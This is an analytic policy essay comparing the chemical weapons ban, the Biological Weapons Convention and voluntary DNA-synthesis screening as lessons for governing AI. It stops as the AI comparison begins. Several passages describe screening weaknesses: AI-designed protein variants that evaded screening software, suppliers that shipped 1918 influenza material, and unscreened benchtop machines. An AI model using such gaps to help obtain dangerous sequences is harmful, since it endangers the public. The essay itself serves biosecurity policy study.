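In March 2018 someone put a Novichok nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived the poisoning, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the nerve agent and gave it to her. Britain blames Russian operatives, and Russia denies it. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

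Both facts can be true, because the OPCW could confirm only the destruction of what Russia had declared. A nerve agent can kill in such small amounts that one laboratory can make enough for an assassination, and visits to industrial plants are not designed to find production on that scale. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but had no mandate to say who had used it.

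Western governments responded by expelling more than 150 Russian officials and imposing sanctions. In 2019 OPCW members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules. Neither step prevented a second attack in August 2020, when somebody poisoned Navalny with another agent of the same family. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council by a single vote in 2023 and failed to regain it in November 2026, when it won 46 votes (TASS, *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, 2026). It is still a party to the treaty and can vote in the annual conference.

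Britain could have demanded a challenge inspection in Russia but did not, and no government appears to have requested one anywhere by late November 2026. An accuser has to name a site, may reveal how its spies found out about it, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Novichok is hard to catch this way because a few grams can be removed long before inspectors arrive. The power to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but after nearly 30 years without a request, governments have little reason to fear one.

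The OPCW's staff can do very little unless a member asks them to act. The director-general told the Council in March that they had no authority to act on their own initiative over allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan. Ukraine did ask for help, and the OPCW has confirmed that several battlefield samples from there contained CS, a riot-control gas. Police may use CS against rioters, but the treaty forbids it as a method of warfare. Ukraine blamed Russia in a national report published in November 2026. Britain endorsed that finding in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. The staff have standing power to do that only for Syria, so members would have to agree to extend it.

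### A cult with its own factory

Private groups have also made nerve agents. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, bought ingredients through its own companies and built a plant near Mount Fuji designed to make about 70 tonnes of sarin. The cult killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

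The attack happened before the CWC came into force, so it was not a failure of inspection. Routine inspections probably would not have prevented it, because they cover declared sites and a cult would not declare a nerve-gas factory. The treaty's requirements for national law might have helped more. Each member must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids its government to do, which gives the police grounds to act before an attack. Japan had no law that specifically banned making sarin until April 1995, after the attack.

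Suspicion alone had some effect. On New Year's Day 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near Aum's compound. The cult then destroyed its stock and disguised the plant, so in March its chemists had to make a new batch in a hurry. That batch was only about 30 per cent pure, which probably saved many lives.

The suppliers had not stopped Aum. The cult's companies looked like ordinary customers, and sellers who asked no questions sold to them. Sellers are well placed to notice an odd order, but they need a reason to check it and a way to learn what the customer is buying elsewhere.

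### Export controls without a treaty

The Australia Group tries to provide both. Australia called its first meeting in 1985, after Iraq had bought materials for its chemical weapons from Western companies. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, equipment and biological agents, and each requires its exporters to obtain licences for them.

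The most useful rule requires a member that refuses an export to tell the others, who must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Without that rule, a careful government would lose the sale to a less careful one. The lists can also include ingredients and equipment that the CWC does not cover, and members can update them without amending a treaty.

The Australia Group coordinated export controls informally, so its effectiveness depended on its members' national laws. Its early record was mixed. Iraq gassed Halabja three years after the group first met. In the late 1980s a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, although West Germany belonged to the group. A court sent the company's head to prison, and the West German government tightened its export laws.

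The group also excludes China and Russia, and some developing countries regard it as a rich countries' club that withholds technology from fellow members of the CWC. The group can slow down a buyer who needs foreign supplies, but it can do little about a country that makes its own. It is a fairly cheap and useful supplement to the treaty, but it could not have replaced the treaty because it did not require anyone to destroy chemical weapons.

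### The OPCW looks at AI

In March 2026 the OPCW published *Artificial Intelligence*, which 15 experts had worked on for a year. They find that AI can already help chemists plan how to make a molecule and predict its toxicity, so the same tools could let someone design a poison faster and with less training. They pay particular attention to automated laboratories, which clients can sometimes run remotely. Aum's chemists struggled with production, and automation that requires less human skill might make it easier. It could also remove some of the signs inspectors use to recognise a weapons programme. So far, though, the experts find that these laboratories are used mainly in advanced research.

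The 16 recommendations are mostly about the OPCW's own work. They include hiring AI specialists, using AI to look for inconsistencies in declarations, and searching for new routes to known nerve agents, including routes that use only unlisted chemicals. That search could itself be dangerous if the results leaked.

The recommendations call only for outreach to AI companies. The OPCW would keep a list of firms that sell AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and would try to make those firms aware of the risks. It would also work with experts from member states to draw up warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. But most of those patterns would appear in the companies' own records, which the recommendations don't require them to share.

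Sofi (2026) makes the same complaint more bluntly in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. The OPCW cannot require a company in San Francisco to submit its safety tests for review or to consult anyone before releasing a model. Anthropic has advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives to test what its models can do, and OpenAI has reportedly sought someone similar, but these people answer to their employers. Sofi wants companies to be required to disclose such tests to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

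The OPCW has no power of its own over chemical companies either. Its inspectors can enter a plant because the plant's government joined the treaty and passed a law that lets them in. No government has agreed to let them examine an AI model.

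## What the uninspected ban on biological weapons achieved

The ban on biological weapons took effect 22 years before the ban on chemical ones, but it has never had inspectors. It began when one country decided to give up its biological weapons without waiting for a treaty.

### The United States gives up first

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and limit its research to defence. He explained that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics (Nixon 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He also endorsed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons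 made by living things, and the country destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, Nixon ended the biological weapons programme just as 25 years of work were producing useful results. The United States could do without these weapons because it had nuclear ones, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled that Nixon meant to respond to any germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to the administration that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. A superpower therefore had good reason to discourage everyone from developing them.

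### What the treaty requires

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It now has 189 members, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. They must destroy any they have, refuse to help others get them, and ban them within their own territory.

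Like the chemical treaty, the BWC defines a weapon by its purpose. It bans germs and toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification, along with equipment for using them in war. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the ban also covers viruses that nobody has designed yet. But the treaty sets no numerical limits, so each member largely judges for itself how much anthrax its vaccine research needs.

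A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that country or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation, so this route is unlikely to work against any of them or their close allies. No member asked the Council to investigate until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The accusation resembled earlier Soviet ones. In testimony published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the historian Milton Leitenberg described decades of false Soviet claims that America was using germ weapons. Such claims also make it easier for a real violator to dismiss a true accusation as propaganda.

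Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. In recent years only about half have done so, and nobody checks what they report. The Soviet Union submitted reports while hiding the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. It helped to negotiate the BWC and then greatly expanded its programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the standard history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012), counts 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Many worked for Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The programme produced weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox,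 among other diseases.

American deception may have made this worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the two historians' suggestion that US intelligence spread false stories of a secret American programme after 1969. Soviet officials seem to have believed the stories and increased anthrax production as a result. In a stag hunt, a false belief that the other side is cheating is enough to ruin the agreement. Inspectors might have corrected that belief. The stories can explain only part of the Soviet programme, though, because it was already decades old.

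The expansion also counts against the view of Emery-Xu and colleagues that states gave up biological weapons because they had little military use compared with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still thought biological weapons were worth a great deal of money and risk.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the laboratory and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Some Western scientists, including Meselson, thought the meat story plausible. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending from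 the laboratory, and that sheep and cattle had died of anthrax further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

Outsiders learned the size of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, followed with more details in 1992, when the treaty had been in force for 17 years.

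The Soviet Union suffered almost no punishment. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately in 1990, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev while negotiating with him over Germany and nuclear arms. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits with both countries, but the visits stopped within a few years, before outsiders had gained access to Russia's military laboratories. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the two historians' finding that the most important sites are still closed to outsiders. Western governments also paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. This was probably wise, since unemployed experts might have sold their skills elsewhere, but it was hardly a deterrent to other governments.

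### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when it had to after losing the Gulf War. By then it had made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and loaded some into bombs and missile warheads. The UN inspectors who arrived after the war had much wider powers than any arms treaty gives, but they needed four years to get Iraq to admit it had made these weapons.

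South Africa, a full member, ran a secret programme called Project Coast from 1981 into the 1990s. It was much smaller and seems to have aimed mainly at assassination. Its scientists put anthrax in cigarettes and botulinum toxin in drinks. Most of what outsiders know about this work came out at the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998. A court acquitted the programme's head, Wouter Basson, of all criminal charges in 2002.

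### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi discoveries persuaded many governments that the BWC needed inspectors. Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995, and by spring 2001 their chairman had produced a text of about 200 pages. It would have created an international organisation and required four main things:

- Members would declare their defence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites.
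- Staff of the organisation would visit some declared sites, chosen at random, for up to two days.
- They could make further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration.
- A member could ask for an investigation of a suspicious site or a suspected attack, subject to the organisation's council.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no redrafting would save it. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, and would put secret defence research and companies' confidential information at risk. The talks required consensus, so American opposition ended them. The protocol might have failed anyway, because China, Iran and others also had objections.

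The first American argument was fairly strong. During the random visits, the host government would have decided what the visitors saw. A country with a hidden weapons plant would not have declared it, and could have steered visitors away from anything embarrassing at the sites it had declared.

The second argument looked different six weeks later, when the New York Times revealed several secret American defence projects. In one, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to find out whether a terrorist or hostile state could do the same without being noticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria. The project supported the claim that inspectors would miss small plants. But other countries could easily mistake such work for a weapons programme, and the United States had good reason to explain it to them.

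Drug and biotechnology companies had their own fears, and the main American drug industry association opposed random visits. A sample of a chemical shows a competitor what a product contains, but a few living cells could let a thief grow a strain that a company may have spent years breeding to make an antibiotic efficiently. Companies also worried that visitors would contaminate sterile production lines and that customers would take an investigation as a sign of guilt.

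These fears had some basis. Russian officials had toured Pfizer plants during the mutual visits of the 1990s, and the company disliked the experience. British trial inspections suggested that companies could protect their secrets by controlling access and forbidding inspectors to take samples, but each of these protections would also help a dishonest company.

### Can anyone inspect biology?

Sceptics point out that living weapons reproduce. A million bacteria that divide every half hour could become a million billion in about 15 hours, given enough nutrients and space. So instead of a stockpile that inspectors could find and count, a government can keep a small frozen sample and a vaccine factory, and start production when war seems likely. After a thorough cleaning, the tanks that grew the bacteria can go back to making vaccines. Many dangerous germs also occur in nature, so finding traces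 of anthrax may prove nothing.

Errors would be common even if inspectors were good. Suppose that two plants in a thousand make weapons, and that an inspection has a 50 per cent chance of raising the alarm at a guilty plant and a 2 per cent chance at an innocent one. Inspecting a thousand plants would produce, on average, one true alarm and about 20 false ones. An alarm could justify further questions, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions.

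Supporters of inspection reply that, besides growing a germ in a fermenter, a serious weapons programme needs ways to dry the agent, spread it through the air and test it on animals, and people who can do all this without falling ill. Iraq gave itself away partly by importing about 39 tonnes of growth medium (food for bacteria), far more than its hospitals could use. When British and American experts toured Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw huge fermenters and a chamber for testing explosions. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was real.

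Both sides are right, but about different programmes. Inspectors with real access would have had a good chance of raising suspicion about the Soviet programme, which had 65,000 staff, but a very poor chance of finding Project Coast's poisoned cigarettes. The 2001 protocol would have given inspectors less access than they had in Iraq, so they might have missed even some large programmes. The protocol would still have given governments a routine way to ask questions, which they lacked after Sverdlovsk.

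### What governments did instead

In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member, including those outside the BWC, to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control related materials. A committee collects reports on what countries have done, but it cannot inspect countries or punish those that do little. Each government decides which controls are appropriate, including whether companies that make DNA must screen their orders.

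The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack if any UN member asks. The General Assembly set up this procedure in 1987. It does not require the Security Council's approval, so no country can veto an investigation. Secretaries-General have used it for chemical weapons, including in Syria in 2013, but never for biological ones. The procedure covers only alleged use, so it would not have applied to Biopreparat's production. Investigators also need permission to enter the country concerned.

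BWC members returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more doubtful, after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. AI could help analysts compare a country's declarations with its imports and scientific papers, but it can't give inspectors access to a closed laboratory. At the talks in August 2026, the American delegation was still raising questions about wording on "legally binding" measures.

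That August session ended with only a short procedural report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of their draft recommendations. The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because the group works by consensus and, if members reject the final document, they need not honour the parts they have already accepted. Members still disagree about when a country may refuse to export biological materials and equipment, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also identifies as deeply contested. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, while the United States has resisted letting donors outside the treaty, such as the EU, contribute to a fund for cooperation.

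The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a full review of the treaty in 2027. An agreement would give the BWC a system for scientific advice, another for helping members with peaceful biology, and a new group to discuss compliance and verification, but it would not create inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum would be better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice.

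### How much credit the ban deserves

The BWC's clearest achievement is that no government now openly defends having biological weapons. CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping the weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. This is plausible, because the treaty gives exporters a reason to refuse suspicious orders and gives police a law to enforce. It also forces a violator to hide its program, which is expensive, and any employee who knows about the program could expose it, as Pasechnik did.

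But governments had other reasons to avoid biological weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The United States gave them up more than five years before the treaty took effect, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision, though it made the decision harder to reverse. Nobody can say how many other countries would have built biological weapons without the ban.

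The small number of known programmes since 1975 is also weak evidence that members have complied. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret programme, and that outsiders would have a 30 per cent chance of discovering it within ten years. If ten years pass without a discovery, the chance that the programme exists falls only to about 7 per cent. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, ten years without a discovery would reduce the chance that the programme exists to about 2 per cent.

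Without inspectors, governments rely mostly on intelligence, which has both underestimated and overestimated weapons programmes. Western agencies badly underestimated the Soviet programme. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after claiming, among other things, that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, but investigators later found none. UN inspectors, who had returned to Iraq a few months before the invasion, had not found any either, although they still had questions about its old anthrax. In recent years the State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes. Russia denies it, and the BWC gives other members no way to check.

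## Voluntary screening by DNA synthesis companies

The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, but companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse orders. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs. The largest companies began checking orders long before any law required it, so their record is a close test of whether private firms can control a dual-use technology by themselves.

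### What the companies sell and what they check

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, usually written as A, C, G and T. Customers send a sequence of these letters to a supplier online, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. This service has sped up vaccine development and lets small teams do work that once needed a major institution. It could also be used to make dangerous viruses, which became clear in 2002 when researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

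Screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with large databases of known organisms. Under US guidance from 2010, described in EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the software checks each stretch of 200 letters and the six protein sequences that the DNA could encode. There are six because cells read DNA three letters at a time and can start at any of three positions on either of the molecule's two strands. The software flags the sequence if its best match is a regulated germ or toxin. A cruder rule would constantly flag the many genes that dangerous bacteria share with harmless relatives.

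A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a specialist examines each flagged order before the company decides whether to sell. The company also checks who the customer is and what she wants the DNA for. The US health department's current guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, asks suppliers to verify that each recipient of a "sequence of concern" is legitimate, and asks everyone involved to keep records of the transfer.

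### Five competitors agree on a standard

Early screening was inconsistent. When New Scientist surveyed suppliers in 2005, only five of the 12 that replied said they screened every order, and three didn't screen at all. The next year a Guardian reporter bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA from a British supplier, which said it had not known what it was selling. According to JCVI, an American genomics institute, a US advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government issue screening guidelines. The government didn't publish a draft until 27 November 2009.

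Five companies (Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol for checking orders and customers. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, there were official guidelines for researchers who worked with recombinant DNA, but none for companies that made DNA to order. The firms also had selfish reasons to act, as chemical companies did in the 1980s. One attack with a virus made from mail-order DNA could have ruined the whole industry, and a standard that worked might keep governments from imposing a clumsier one.

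The companies initially disagreed about how strict screening should be. Earlier in 2009, DNA2.0 and GENEART had proposed a cheaper check that relied on automation, and other firms objected. The consortium's protocol kept review by human experts. So competition produced some pressure towards a weaker standard, but criticism from within the industry was enough to resist it.

The government's final text, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, followed in October 2010 and was also voluntary. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker supported this approach in *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argued that governments should encourage good industry practice instead of regulating, because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology changes. The consortium did update its protocol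 in 2017, seven years before the US government made any funding conditional on screening.

The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, which is an impressive share for a voluntary group. The figure measures how much DNA the members could make, not how many suppliers screen. Someone with bad intentions is likely to look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the other 20 per cent may matter more than its size suggests.

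### Who pays for screening

The main expense in screening DNA orders is specialist staff rather than software. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which draws on interviews with synthesis companies and scientists who favour legislation, lists three free tools: the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that the price of genes keeps falling while screening costs are "kind of fixed", because a highly paid employee has to look into anything that resembles a hit.

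Suppose a gene sells for $1,000, and one order in 50 needs $200 of a specialist's time. Screening then costs an average of $4 an order, or 0.4 per cent of the price. If the price falls to $100, the same $4 is 4 per cent of it, which could be a large part of the profit. These numbers are invented, but the increase in screening's share of the price follows from what Gronvall describes. A competitor that skips screening can charge $4 less and deliver sooner.

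Customers have little reason to pay more for DNA from a company that screens its orders. Protection against an epidemic is a public good, so a university that buys from such a company is no safer than one that doesn't. The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies little reason to screen, because a small DNA company could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, and investigators might never find out where the attacker bought the DNA.

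This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but with a fairly small reward for cheating, which probably explains why the leading companies have kept screening for 17 years. Their reputations with drug companies and universities are worth more to them than the few dollars an order they would save by stopping. A new company that has no reputation to protect and sells mainly on price has less reason to screen.

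### How often dangerous orders get through

In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders with 38 suppliers for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of them, including consortium members, shipped it.

This is a very poor result for voluntary screening, but it doesn't mean that a terrorist would succeed 36 times out of 38. The buyers were real biosecurity researchers, so a criminal might have had more trouble with the customer check. Someone who obtained the material would also still have to produce a working virus, which hardly any of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues managed to do even with a full laboratory. Esvelt helped to found SecureDNA, which gives him an interest in showing that other tools fall short, but that is unlikely to explain why 36 companies shipped the material.

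*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says several studies have shown that a determined buyer can get hazardous sequences from suppliers that screen badly or not at all. It concludes that two decades of promoting voluntary measures have not produced the coverage or quality of screening needed.

Refusing a dangerous order protects nobody if the buyer can get it filled elsewhere. Suppose ten suppliers each catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, independently, and do not report them. A buyer who tries all ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one order through. If the first supplier to refuse alerts the police, and they stop the buyer from trying the others, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Shared reporting can therefore do more good than a considerable improvement in any one company's software, but each company has to report its own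 customers, some of whom will be innocent and resent it.

### A flaw that the industry repaired first

Voluntary action looks much better in the case of AI-designed proteins. In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reported in Science that some of these proteins could evade the screening software that suppliers use. The team had used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, and the four screening programs they tested missed many of them. Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show that the variants would have been dangerous.

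Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that the team warned the screening companies privately, and that the companies wrote and released fixes before the paper appeared. After the updates, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. In the race described earlier, the defenders found the flaw before attackers did and used their head start to fix it. No regulator ordered this, and one probably couldn't have done it faster.

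However, the fix doesn't cover the remaining 3 per cent, and it does nothing for a supplier that doesn't install it. There will also be more flaws. In August 2026 researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. Software that looks for resemblance to known germs will have to cope with a growing number of sequences that have never existed in nature. The Hindustan Times article points out that somebody has to fund the updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them. The companies have managed the funding fairly well, but a voluntary scheme has no good way to make sure suppliers use the updates.

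### From guidance to a condition on grants

The US government has moved slowly towards compulsion, mostly by attaching conditions to its research money.

| Date | Measure | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Health department guidance for suppliers | Nobody |
| October 2023 | Revised guidance, extended to customers and makers of benchtop machines | Nobody |
| April 2024 | White House framework | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
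| May 2025 | Executive order to revise or replace the framework | Federal agencies |
| November 2026 | New national policy, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, with tests and penalties |

ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required scientists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and largely vouched for themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, which arrived 15 months late. The delay left suppliers facing a stricter standard in the 2024 framework, due on 13 October 2026. It required them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on an official list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New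 DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared. Such delays are a good example of what Tucker disliked about regulation.

The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Suppliers that want federally funded customers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
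- They must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will test suppliers and software by trying to get past them, instead of relying on the suppliers' word.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

This deals with most of the weaknesses the tests exposed, on paper. But NIST's duties depend on funding it may not get, and a later president can change the policy without Congress's approval.

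Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for companies selling in the EU. Both came after the American framework and some 15 years after the consortium's protocol.

### Why the companies asked for a law

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories admit that the evidence about AI and present-day biological threats is "genuinely mixed", but see "a real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from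 obtaining biological weapons. They add that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Records would let investigators trace a threat that screening missed, and knowing this may deter some buyers.

The signatures from the DNA industry are more revealing, because these signatories know firsthand what voluntary screening has achieved and still want the law to require screening. They include the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, and James Diggans, who chairs the consortium's board. The chief technology officer of ATUM also signed. ATUM, then called DNA2.0, was one of the consortium's five founders.

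Their motive is easy to understand, since companies that already screen would have few new costs, while their cheaper competitors would have to start paying for screening. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. Established firms could use complicated rules to burden their challengers, as critics of Amodei's "cartel" accuse AI companies of trying to do, but free screening tools make that risk much smaller here. AEI, which usually favours free markets, argues that uniform standards would support innovation and make it harder for a few firms to capture the regulator. After talking to suppliers and their customers, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) also recommended an enforceable system in its *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025).

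Several people who might be expected to oppose regulation also signed, including Dean Ball, whose exception for catastrophic risks covers this case, and Alex Tabarrok, an economist at the free-market Mercatus Center. The AI executives' support is less impressive because the duty would fall on others. Koonin notes that the letter leaves open whether AI companies should also face biosecurity rules.

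Congress has two bills to consider. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already hoping for a combined bill in the next Congress. California has considered its own version, but one of the letter's signatories warns in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that buyers could easily get around rules that differ from state to state.

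### Private buyers, benchtop machines and foreign suppliers

The private standard applied only to companies that chose to adopt it, and the new federal policy affects only those that want federally funded customers. A supplier that sells solely to private laboratories, companies and individuals still has no federal duty to screen. Larger suppliers may well screen all customers because running two systems would be inconvenient, but the firms most likely to serve a dangerous buyer have the least reason to screen.

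Benchtop synthesisers are a newer gap because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. The November policy requires new machines bought with federal money to refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. It does much less about machines that laboratories already own. Gronvall points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them. She adds that people can alter an organism's DNA without ordering any from a supplier, and she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

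A national rule can't bind foreign suppliers' sales to foreign customers, but it may still influence them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening worldwide through commercial incentives, without a treaty. This is plausible because North America accounts for about 55 per cent of the market, according to a market-research estimate cited by AEI, and a foreign company that screens its American orders could screen the rest at little extra cost. But a foreign company that serves only its home market, or a government that makes its own DNA, would lose nothing by ignoring the American rules.

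## Whether the weapons record carries over to AI

Across chemical weapons, biological weapons and DNA screening, compliance was better where there were inspectors. Governments have destroyed the 72,000 tonnes of agents they declared under the chemical weapons ban, which has inspectors. The Soviet Union expanded its germ programme after joining the biological weapons ban, which has no inspectors. DNA suppliers mostly checked themselves, and 36 out of 38 shipped material from a deadly virus. But the three regimes also differ in other ways that could explain these results, so the comparison alone can't establish that inspection works or that AI needs it.

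| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Voluntary DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Regular visits to declared sites, but no challenge inspection so far | None | Only test orders by outside researchers, until the US policy of November 2026 |
| Military value of what the rules forbid | Low against a well-equipped army, higher against people without masks | Disputed: the United States gave the weapons up, the Soviet Union built more | Low, since an army can make its own DNA |
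| Industry's interest | Support, to protect exports and reputation | Fear of losing trade secrets to visitors | Support from leading suppliers, which already pay for screening |
| Number of actors | 193 members, eight declared stockpiles, over 5,000 industrial sites | 189 members, and many ordinary laboratories and vaccine plants | Dozens of suppliers, with about 80 per cent of capacity in one group |
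| Chokepoint | Ingredients with few legitimate buyers | Weak, because germs multiply and many occur in nature | The order, unless the buyer owns a benchtop machine |
| Known violations | Syria, and poisonings that Western governments blame on Russia | The Soviet Union and South Africa | Many failed tests, no known attack |

### Did inspectors make the difference?

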